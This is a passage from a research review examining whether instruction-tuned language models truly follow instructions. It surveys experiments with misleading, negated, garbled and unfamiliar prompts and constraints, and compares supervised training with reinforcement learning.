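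When the prompt was misleading, people mostly did the task it described, while the models mostly did natural language inference (NLI). When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people never gave the NLI answer, T0++ and GPT-4 always did, and the other two models did 60% of the time. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, though with large differences between prompts. Each misleading prompt had only five items, so the individual percentages are rough.

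The two halves of this experiment show why robustness is hard to distinguish from inattention. When the instruction is replaced with an irrelevant remark, a model that uses instructions might default to the obvious task because the remark contains nothing to follow. A model that never uses instructions would give the same answer. The two differ only when the instruction is clear and requires an answer other than the default.

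### Definitions reduced to their labels

A second group of experiments removed content from the instructions during training as well as testing. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions with task definitions cut down to the permitted answers. For a task about incoherent stories, the definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Tasks that call for free text got no definition at all. These models did almost as well on held-out tasks as models given the full definitions, whether they had trained on 10 examples per task or 800. A 3-billion-parameter T0 retrained the same way scored 60.7, against 61.9 with its original prompts.

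Both versions of the T5 prompts still contained two worked examples, which often reveal the task by themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a definition adds little to examples and a list of labels. It doesn't show that a model can do without both. FLAN, whose prompts had no examples, lost much of its gain when trained without instructions.

Kung and Peng next replaced the worked example in the training prompts with a wrong one. An analogy task might show "soda : can. water : ?" with the wrong container as the answer. With up to 50 training examples per task, the models did almost as well as those trained with correct worked examples, but at 200 they fell slightly behind. Wrong worked examples in the test prompt lowered the scores of all the models, mostly on analogies. Even the models that had seen only wrong worked examples in training were therefore using the content of the examples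 at test time.

They compared T5 with a program that picks a permitted answer at random, which scores 42.6% on classification tasks. After training on a single example per task, T5 gave a permitted answer on 97% of classification items, up from 27%, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 43%. With 200 training examples per task, its accuracy reached 52%. Guessing could therefore account for about three-quarters of the total gain on classification, although it can't explain any gain on tasks that require written text.

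The same analysis partly explains why T0 gained almost nothing on these tasks in the test by Wang and colleagues. T0 had some of the skill, but the unfamiliar test format hid it. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's classification answers were among the permitted ones. When they restricted its output to the permitted answers, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, above the 47% of a small Tk-Instruct under the same restriction.

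The study also tested two larger models. LLaMA-7B lost only about three points when it was trained and tested with simplified definitions. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, received the simplified definitions only at test time. Its classification accuracy fell from 45% to 42%, but its ROUGE-L score on writing tasks fell from 44 to 35. The prompt still contained a worked example, so the full definition was clearly helping Alpaca beyond what the example provided.

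Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, tested which parts of a task definition affect performance. They sorted the sentences of every definition by content, such as what the input is, what to do with it and what each label means, then removed one kind of content at a time and retrained. Their prompts also contained two worked examples. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on 76 tasks held out from training.

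| What the definition contained | Classification, 0.77 billion parameters | Classification, 3 billion | Writing tasks, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60.2 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Everything except descriptions of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Everything except the labels and their meanings | 55.1 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| The same words in random order | 57.2 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| Task category, domain, type of reasoning and labels only | 59.3 | 73.4 | 39.2 |
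| Nothing | 53.5 | 55.6 | 36.0 |

Definitions without label information helped no more than empty ones. On classification tasks, a form listing the task's category and labels worked as well as a full definition. The definitions seem to help the model identify a familiar task, which fits both template retrieval and ability selection.

However, the larger model scored almost 7 points higher on classification when the instruction's words were in their normal order, which should not matter to a model that only picks out keywords. Yin and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the input are unnecessary, but removing them lowered the larger model's classification score by 6 points, though it raised the smaller model's.

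They also split the classification tasks by whether the same set of labels had occurred in training. When it hadn't, removing the list of labels lowered performance by 16 points. When it had, removing the list did not lower performance, but removing the explanation of what each label meant lowered it by 13 points. "Yes" stands for entailment in one task and for duplicate questions in another, and the models evidently used the explanation to tell which meaning applied, though perhaps only by recognizing which familiar yes/no task they had been given.

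Yin and colleagues then searched for the shortest definition that worked. Their program deleted a phrase from a definition whenever the deletion did not lower the score on 100 examples, and they checked the result on another 100. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this left 41% of the text and raised the score from 50.3 to 53.1. The deleted parts sometimes included the main verb of the instruction. Such a search finds a shorter prompt that happens to suit the model, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the deleted words when they were present. Some of them must have affected the output, since removing them improved it.

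### Unfamiliar and garbled wordings

Paraphrasing an instruction, by contrast, should not change the output. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench, and compared these with wordings from the models' tuning data. With the new instructions, average accuracy was 2.2 points lower for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, 2.8 for T0++ and 5.6 for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Flan-T5's drop did not shrink as the model grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

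A few drops were much larger than the averages. On the yes/no dataset Winowhy, T0++ fell from 99.6% to 60.9%, which accounts for most of its loss on yes/no tasks. Alpaca fell from 51% to 18% on the evidence-checking task Vitamin C. On MMLU, whose questions all have the same four-option form, no model lost more than 2.2 points. The worst cases fit the template retrieval account, which predicts a drop when a wording is unlike any in training. But on most tasks the models performed about as well with the new wording as with the old, so what they had learned was usually not tied to particular phrases.

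Sun and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from seven BIG-bench tasks, which they gave to Flan-T5 with six kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct, from the most similar training task | 60.5 |
| Wrong for the task, but from the training data and with the right answer format | 57.4 |
| Correct, newly written by the students | 56.8 |
| Correct, written by the task's designer | 56.4 |
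| Nonsensical | 39.3 |
| The first instruction, negated | 30.0 |

Models did about as well with familiar but wrong instructions as with correct but new ones. The wrong instructions scored 0.6 points higher, which is well within the variation between wordings. This shows that the input and the answer format often reveal the task without a correct instruction.

The last row is a control with a negated instruction, which the model apparently followed on some tasks and ignored on others. On a task about combinations of concepts, accuracy was 78% with the first instruction, 64% with nonsense and 11% with the negated instruction. The score probably counts the ordinary answers as correct, in which case the model was avoiding the right answer as instructed. On language identification, negation lowered accuracy only from 39% to 37%.

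Training on messier instructions might help models that depend too much on clean, familiar wording. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned open models on versions of a 122,806-example set in which the share of garbled instructions ranged from none to all. They garbled instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. This had little effect on the MMLU score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. When every test instruction was garbled, the model scored 68.9 after training on clean instructions and 69.2 after training with every instruction garbled.

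On BIG-Bench Hard the difference was larger. With all the test instructions garbled, the untuned model scored 54.9, the model tuned on clean instructions 50.6, and the one tuned on a half-garbled set 54.8. Tuning on clean instructions had made the model more dependent on well-formed instructions, and including garbled ones in training undid this. The result is weak evidence on whether tuning requires intelligible instructions, because tuning barely changed the scores on either benchmark when the test instructions were clean, so there may have been little to learn from the instructions.

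### Negated instructions and swapped labels

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) took 300 items from each of nine datasets and reversed the instruction, for example by asking for "an inappropriate ending" to a sentence. Larger versions of GPT-3, OPT, T0 and InstructGPT did worse on the reversed instructions than smaller versions.

Larger models can score lower on reversed instructions even if they understand negation no less well than smaller ones. If a model picks the same option under both instructions, an accuracy of a on the original task becomes 1 − a on the reversed one, and the average is always 50%. A small model that scores 60% on the original task then scores 40% on the reversed one, and a large model that scores 90% scores 10%. The averages that Jang and colleagues report are close to 50% at all sizes. The larger models were better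 at the original task and ignored the reversal just as the smaller ones did.

Three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of the items averaged at least 31 points more than any model. Fine-tuning smaller versions of OPT on reversed instructions raised their scores on reversed instructions but lowered their scores on the original ones by about as much. Models that had learned to pick the wrong option whatever the instruction would show the same pattern.

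Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, kept the task the same but changed the answer words, as in the last two rows of the worked example. They used nine two-label datasets for sentiment, NLI, paraphrase and similar tasks. They stated in each instruction which word to write for which label, information that was missing from the "cat" and "dog" prompts.

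Models of up to 30 billion parameters did worse when the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" than when they were ordinary ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did almost equally well with both. This is good evidence that the strongest models of 2023 used the content of the instruction, since a model that ignored its definitions of the arbitrary labels could only guess which one to give.

Reversed labels were harder. Averaged over reversed sets that used the dataset's own label names, "1" and "0", and "yes" and "no", ChatGPT scored 11.8 points lower than with ordinary labels, and GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, the tuned version of OPT, scored well below 50%, which means they mostly kept to the familiar answers. OPT-IML did so more often at 30 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion.

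When models had to swap the dataset's own label names, such as writing "contradiction" for an entailed sentence, even GPT-4 averaged close to 50%, though it may not have been guessing. Li and colleagues note that large models still did very well on some tasks with swapped names, including sentiment. If GPT-4 was one of those models, it must have done worse than guessing on some other tasks, which would suggest that it applied the swap where the judgement was easy and reverted to the usual label elsewhere. Letting the models write out their reasoning first helped the larger ones, but only ChatGPT and GPT-4 then beat guessing.

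One response is to train models so that they depend less on particular answer words. *Flipped Learning* does this by reversing the direction of prediction. Instead of ranking each option o by p(o | I, x), the model in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners* (2022) learns to predict the instruction from the input and a candidate answer, and it chooses the answer that makes the instruction most probable. By Bayes' rule,

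p(I | x, o) = p(o | I, x) · p(I | x) / p(o | x).

The term p(I | x) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The flipped score also divides by p(o | x), which removes the advantage of a word the model would favour whatever the instruction, as it might favour "yes" over "foo".

On 20 pairs of labels, many of them absent from training, the flipped model clearly beat other 3-billion-parameter models. The standard models did best mostly with labels they had trained on. The paper points out that T0's tests mostly used "yes" and "no", which were frequent answers in its training. Some of the apparent generalization to new tasks may therefore have depended on familiar answer words. This is consistent with the results of Yin and colleagues, whose models lost 16 points without a list of unfamiliar labels.

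### Conflicts with familiar tasks in newer models

Most of these results come from models that are now several generations old. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a similar test on five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, still small by 2026 standards. They used three datasets for each of three tasks. The contrary instructions were to pick a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, to give the opposite label on sentiment classification, and to return twice the answer on arithmetic problems. Each instruction came in three wordings.

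A model could score low under a contrary instruction because it can't do the task at all. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore consider only the items that a model answers correctly under the normal instruction. Their failure rate is the share of those items on which the model still gives the ordinary answer when told not to. The table gives normal accuracy and then the failure rate, both in percent, for one dataset per task.

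| Parameters (billions) | Reading questions (RACE-Middle) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 / 96 | 82 / 94 | 9 / 61 |
| 2 | 81 / 98 | 85 / 84 | 6 / 22 |
| 4 | 91 / 81 | 89 / 37 | 48 / 20 |
| 9 | 93 / 25 | 90 / 50 | 78 / 5 |
| 27 | 95 / 4 | 92 / 9 | 97 / 18 |

If told to return the opposite sentiment for the review of the dull script, the two smallest models would almost always write "negative", even though they judge reviews well. The largest model would nearly always write "positive". On the other two sentiment datasets, the 27-billion-parameter model failed less than 3% of the time.

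The 9-billion-parameter model, in the middle of the table, had a failure rate of 50% on film reviews and 25% on reading questions. A model that guessed between two labels on the reviews and among four options on the questions would have the same rates, so these averages alone don't show that the model followed the instruction. Its averages also combine very different results, because whether it complied depended largely on how the request was phrased. On financial news, the standard deviation of its failure rate across the three wordings was 47 points.

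The arithmetic figures for the smallest models mean little. The 2-billion-parameter model answered only 6% of the 180 problems correctly, so its failure rate is based on about 11 items. The rise from 5% to 18% between the two largest models is better supported, but Farajidizaji and Raina do not explain it.

The test was also demanding, because the models had their reasoning mode switched off and only the first token counted on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks. To comply, a model had to judge the review and reverse the result before writing anything. In some of the failures, the model may therefore have processed the instruction but made an error in applying it. Farajidizaji and Raina also cite 2025 work by Murthy and colleagues, who gave models knowledge and multiple-choice questions with added instructions to modify the answer. They found that even large tuned models can fail to follow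 simple instructions of this kind.

The successes of the 27-billion-parameter model are harder to dismiss. It could still judge a review, and it applied that ability in a way that contradicts the usual task, as flexible instruction following predicts. The main alternative explanation is that its training already included requests for the opposite answer or a deliberately wrong one. Researchers have published reversed labels and negated prompts since 2021, and Farajidizaji and Raina did not examine Qwen3.5's training data. If such requests were common in that data, reversal would be a familiar task that the model could retrieve like any other.

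## Tasks, rules and constraints built to be unfamiliar

Experimenters can ensure that a model has never practised a test task by controlling everything it trains on, but this is practical only for small models and artificial tasks. They can also test large models on rules and constraints that are unlikely to appear in the training data, although outsiders usually cannot check whether they do.

### Rewrite rules and the number of training instructions

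A rewrite rule x → y is an instruction to replace the leftmost occurrence of x in a string with y. For example, the rule "ca → t" turns "bcacabd" into "btcabd". Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small models with GPT-2's design to take a rule and a string and output the rewritten string. The models had no pretraining, so any ability to apply a new rule came from training on other rules.

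The team trained each model on a million examples and varied only the number of distinct rules. Models that saw fewer than 300 rules never succeeded on new ones, despite having over 3,000 examples of each rule, whereas those that saw 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. Success rose abruptly at around 400 rules. With few rules, a model can presumably do well in training by learning each one separately, so a general find-and-replace procedure helps only when there are too many rules for that.

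The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on strings with a strict pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated sequence (abcabc) or a sequence followed by its mirror image (abccba). A model trained on one pattern could apply new rules to strings of the same pattern but scored zero on less regular strings. Training on both repeated letters and repeated sequences did not help. Models trained on all three patterns generalized to less regular strings if they had seen enough rules.

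Variety in the input strings had a similar effect. In one test, the string to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times in the input. Models trained only on inputs with one occurrence scored 41% with 1,000 training rules and 71% with 2,000. When the training inputs had 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 occurrences, both scores were 94%. With 200 rules, the score was zero either way.

They also tried a pretrained model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. It could already do simple replacement from pretraining, so they gave it a harder task. It had to replace a word in a sentence, then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters a stated number of places in the alphabet. If the word was absent, it had to copy the sentence unchanged. After training on few instructions, the model handled only the cases where there was nothing to replace. Training on more varied instructions improved its results on sentences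 that did contain the word.

A model that applied the nearest training rule would usually fail these tests, because "ca → t" and "ca → m" require different outputs. The successful models must therefore have learned a procedure that uses the rule in the prompt. But the task may not have been very new. All the rules have the same form, so one could also describe the experiment as a single task with three inputs: x, y and the string. In that case, an unseen rule is only a new example, which is the mildest of the five degrees of novelty.

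### Averaging over known tasks or fitting a new one

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) study a mathematical version of the same contrast in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their model receives no instructions and has to infer each task from examples in the prompt, so the experiment bears on instruction tuning only by analogy. But in this setting researchers can calculate exactly what a model would predict if it relied on its training tasks, and what it would predict if it could fit a new one.

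In the simplest case, a task is a number w, and each example is a pair (x, y) in which y equals wx plus random noise with variance σ². The model sees several pairs and then has to predict y for a new x. Suppose that training included only the tasks w₁ to w_M. The best strategy for these tasks is to work out how badly each one fits the examples in the prompt,

Eᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢxⱼ)²,

and then take a weighted average in which tasks that fit well count most:

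ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²).

If w can instead be any number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best strategy is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and pulls its slope slightly towards zero:

ŵ = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / (Σⱼ xⱼ² + σ²).

Suppose there are two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the new task w = 2. The error is 1 + 4 = 5 for w = 1 and 9 + 36 = 45 for w = −1, so the weights are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁹⁰. The weighted average is therefore almost exactly 1, although w = 1 fits poorly. Ridge regression estimates w as 10/5.25, or 1.90. The table shows what each method predicts for x = 3, with a familiar task for comparison.

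| Examples in the prompt | Correct y for x = 3 | Averaging over training tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2), a training task | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new task | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

Averaging is a precise form of template retrieval. It does better on familiar tasks, but with these two training tasks it cannot produce a slope outside the range −1 to 1, whatever examples it is given.

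Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on varying numbers of tasks, each with eight weights. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the averaging method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The team gave the models more training data for each task to find where the behaviour changed. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data made the models rely more on averaging. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it made them more like ridge regression, and they solved new tasks almost as well as is mathematically possible.

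The result above the threshold is surprising because averaging over the training tasks would have given a lower training loss than the more general method the models learned. The models also did better on new tasks than a version of averaging that blurs the training tasks together, so they had not just memorized those tasks imprecisely.

A model can also sometimes score well on the instruction-tuning objective while ignoring the instruction. The regression result shows that a model doesn't necessarily take this shortcut.

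The thresholds themselves don't carry over to language models. The regression threshold fell to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller transformer, and roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled. It also fell when training penalized large parameters more heavily. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text comparably, so FLAN's 62 datasets and Tk-Instruct's 757 tasks can't be placed above or below such a threshold. The new tasks were all linear, like the training tasks. A curved relationship between x and y would have been closer to a new task type.

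### Familiar tasks under changed conditions

Experimenters can create an unfamiliar task for a large language model by changing one assumption of a familiar one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One was two-digit addition in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is nine plus three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63, whereas ordinary addition gives 62.

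A model might fail such a task because it missed the changed condition. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question that depends on the same condition, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's percentage accuracy on six of the tasks when it had to reason step by step. The last column gives its accuracy on the easy question under the changed condition.

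| Task and changed condition | Usual version | Changed version | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output, with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Logical inference, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
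| Giving objects' coordinates, with north and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

In the chess task, GPT-4 always identified the starting positions of the swapped pieces correctly, but its judgements of the openings were only slightly better than chance (50%). It could answer a direct question about the instruction but could not apply the change across a sequence of moves. Researchers who measured only the final answer could wrongly conclude that it had ignored the instruction.

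In arithmetic, how common a base is seemed to matter more than how close it is to base 10. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, which programmers use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11, the two closest to base 10. On a task involving directions, Google's PaLM-2 scored 95% with north and south swapped and 84% with the usual directions. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because it had seen a lot of graphics code in which the vertical axis points down. Ability selection predicts this pattern, since it ties performance to what pretraining covered.

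The models did more than recite, though. Guessing would almost never produce the right two-digit sum, and models that did well on the usual version of a task mostly did well on the changed one too. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. The examples removed most of the gap with base 10 without further training, so GPT-4 must already have had much of the ability that the instruction alone failed to bring out. Wu and colleagues emphasize that some gap remained.

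Some of the changed tasks may also just be harder. For instance, a musician recalling a note from a melody in an unusual key might first recall it in the original key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do worse under time pressure but could manage with enough time, though they did not test this.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, has since made models much better at multi-step reasoning, but it does not necessarily remove this weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models of 3 and 7 billion parameters after such training. When the problems included rules that contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller model and from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger. In their written reasoning, the models fell back on what they had memorized. The models were small and the problems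 differed from those in the 2023 study, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do in base 9.

The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026 are the opposite case, because the request was familiar but nobody had the answer. For example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent of a matrix. A model could not have copied a proof from its training data, because none existed. But textbooks and papers are full of theorems followed by proofs, so proving a given statement is a familiar type of task. On the scale of novelty used earlier, the conjecture is a new example, though a very hard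 one. The proofs therefore show what a model can do within a known type of task, but they don't test whether it can handle a new type.

### Output constraints that training did not cover

Everyday requests often combine an ordinary task with constraints, such as "write a product description in under 100 words without using commas". A short program can check many such constraints, so scoring does not depend on overlap with a reference answer. The standard test, IFEval, uses 25 types of constraint. By 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters had scored above 80% on it.

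*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented set of models and their training, tested whether this skill extends to other constraints. The team built a second test with the same structure as IFEval but entirely different constraints. After supervised training, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 scored 72.8% on IFEval and 17.6% on the new test. The best of the six models compared, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 34.5% on the new test.

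The new constraints may have been harder as well as less familiar, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models had merely learned IFEval's constraints. Another result from the same work is more convincing because it compares scores on the same tests. When the team removed a block of synthetic data that included practice with IFEval-style constraints, the IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, but the score on new constraints barely changed, going from 17.6% to 18.0%. The practice had taught the model to follow the constraints it covered without measurably improving its ability to follow constraints in general.

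*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) expanded this approach into IFBench, a test with 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every Nth word in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of early 2025, scored below 50%. The team deliberately chose difficult constraints, so these scores reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

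They then tried to train the skill with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and a program rewards those that satisfy the constraints. Training raises the probability of answers that did better than the others in the group, using the advantage

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is an answer's reward. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each successful answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. No reference answer is involved, so the model can satisfy a constraint in its own way.

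Training used IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Training started from a version that had already been through supervised training and training on human or AI preferences. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model judges the quality of answers.

| Reward in the added training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
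|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and answer quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

A gain of 19 points on constraints absent from training is substantial, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that a larger and more varied set of training constraints helped. However, they designed the training constraints to teach skills that IFBench also tests, such as counting, copying and formatting, so the new constraints closely resembled some of those used in training.

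The drop on AlpacaEval shows that the model's answers got worse overall. In one printed example, the prompt asks how a flower shop should price its plants and adds several constraints, including keywords and a minimum length. The model just repeats the keywords endlessly in bold type. When training also rewarded overall quality, the AlpacaEval score largely recovered, but about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench disappeared. Much of that gain may therefore have come from putting constraints ahead of the rest of the request.

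Reinforcement learning also had a much smaller advantage on new constraints than on familiar ones. It was compared with training on pairs of answers, one that met every constraint and one that did not, with the same starting model, prompts and checking programs. On IFEval, which has the familiar constraints, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 89.7% and the model trained on pairs scored 79.7%. On IFBench, which has the new ones, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%.

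Instruction tuning was not necessary before reinforcement learning. A Qwen2.5 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning scored 53.7% on IFBench, while its instruction-tuned counterpart scored 45.9% after reinforcement learning. The first model was prompted to reason in writing and allowed much longer answers, which may explain its lead. However, it scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval, so it was hardly usable as an assistant.

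Changing the numbers in a familiar constraint can make it less familiar. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and tested them on limits of 1 to 20, with similar shifts for other constraints. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

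IFBench was still in use in August 2026, when *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* described it as more challenging than IFEval. The scores above date from 2025 and do not represent current models.

### Supervised and reinforcement training under changed rules

Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that this kind of training prevents generalization. They used a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. With a jack, a 9, a 4 and an ace, the training rule allows 10 + 9 + 4 + 1, while the new rule requires a solution such as 11 + 9 + 4 × 1.

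Their other task was navigating city streets. In training, the model chose compass directions such as "north", and in the test it had to choose relative ones such as "left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules for a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, before and after each kind of further training. Navigation accuracy is measured per step.

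| Test under the changed rule | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised training lowered every score and reinforcement learning raised every one, but the size of the changes varied widely. On the card game, reinforcement learning added only about three points and left accuracy at 15% or below. In text navigation, supervised training caused a much larger drop, destroying an ability the model already had. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked only after some supervised training, because the model's output format was otherwise too unstable.

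Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, propose a simpler cause. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the statement without losing accuracy. They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, and the test prompt gave them new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

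A model based on Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none with renamed moves. Lin and colleagues then tested it on a "fake" version, in which the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones, and it solved 93%. The model could still play the game but was ignoring the move names in the prompt, which had never varied during training.

To remedy this, they varied that part. For each Sokoban training example, they replaced the names of the moves with random words and stated what each word meant. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried training on written-out reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in percent.

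| Training | Sokoban, usual names | Sokoban, numbered moves | Cards, face cards worth 10 | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| Answers, varied rules | 91 | 89 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 80 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 100 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

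Supervised training with varied rules and written reasoning did better than reinforcement learning in all five columns. This refutes the claim that supervised training can only memorize. It also helps explain Chu and colleagues' result, because they too trained with one fixed rule.

Lin and colleagues go too far when they say that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. In Chu and colleagues' version of the card game, where face cards are worth 11 to 13, training on varied rules raised the score from 6% to only 7%. The large improvement came from written reasoning. Lin and colleagues' examples of varied training rules all assign values of 10 or less, so a king worth 13 also requires arithmetic with a number the model had not practised.

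The two training methods weren't compared under equal conditions either. The written reasoning came from another model that had already trained on the same games by reinforcement learning, so the supervised models were partly learning from the results of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs did not include the varied rules. Lin and colleagues also used scores that included the changed-rule tests to choose which version of each model to report, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

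Later work has begun to examine when each method generalizes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the earlier comparisons differ in training length and whether the data contained long written reasoning. It adds that many of them measure how well a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it acquires new ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a highly simplified model, that reinforcement learning generalizes to new mixtures of problems, and that supervised training does so when its data sufficiently covers the methods those problems require. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their best supervised models were trained on both varied rules and worked-out reasoning.

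*Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how broad that coverage has to be. The researchers studied language models that receive a network of items, such as papers linked by citations, as a series of vectors placed in the prompt. The usual instruction is to say which category a paper belongs to. The researchers changed it in four ways: they rephrased it, replaced the category names with new ones, asked for the least likely category, or replaced the instruction with an irrelevant sentence about ducks planning a concert.

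They then further tuned two of the models, LLaGA and GraphGPT, adding rephrased instructions and new category names to the training data but neither of the other changes. LLaGA improved from 16% to 90% on the task with new category names. When asked for the least likely category, it still gave the usual answer in over 98% of the cases it had originally got right, slightly more often than before. GraphGPT avoided the usual answer in 48% of such cases before the extra tuning and 28% afterwards, while its accuracy on the original task rose from 54% to 59%.

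The duck sentence is a less reliable test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues count any category name as a failure, but the prompt still listed the categories, and a person might reasonably guess that the task was to choose one. The request for the least likely category is not ambiguous in this way. For both kinds of instruction added to the training data, the right answer was still the correct category, so the models could keep giving it without reading the request. Random names for Sokoban moves worked because a model could not choose a valid move without reading what the names meant.

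## How much was already learned in pretraining

According to ability selection, tuning mainly gives a model access to what it learned in pretraining. The early jump after 160 examples fits this, though part of it probably came from learning the format. A stronger test is to tune a model on data without instructions, or on a single task, and see whether it still answers other kinds of request. On this view the word "unseen" is also doubtful, because a task missing from the tuning data may be common in the pretraining data.

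### A thousand examples

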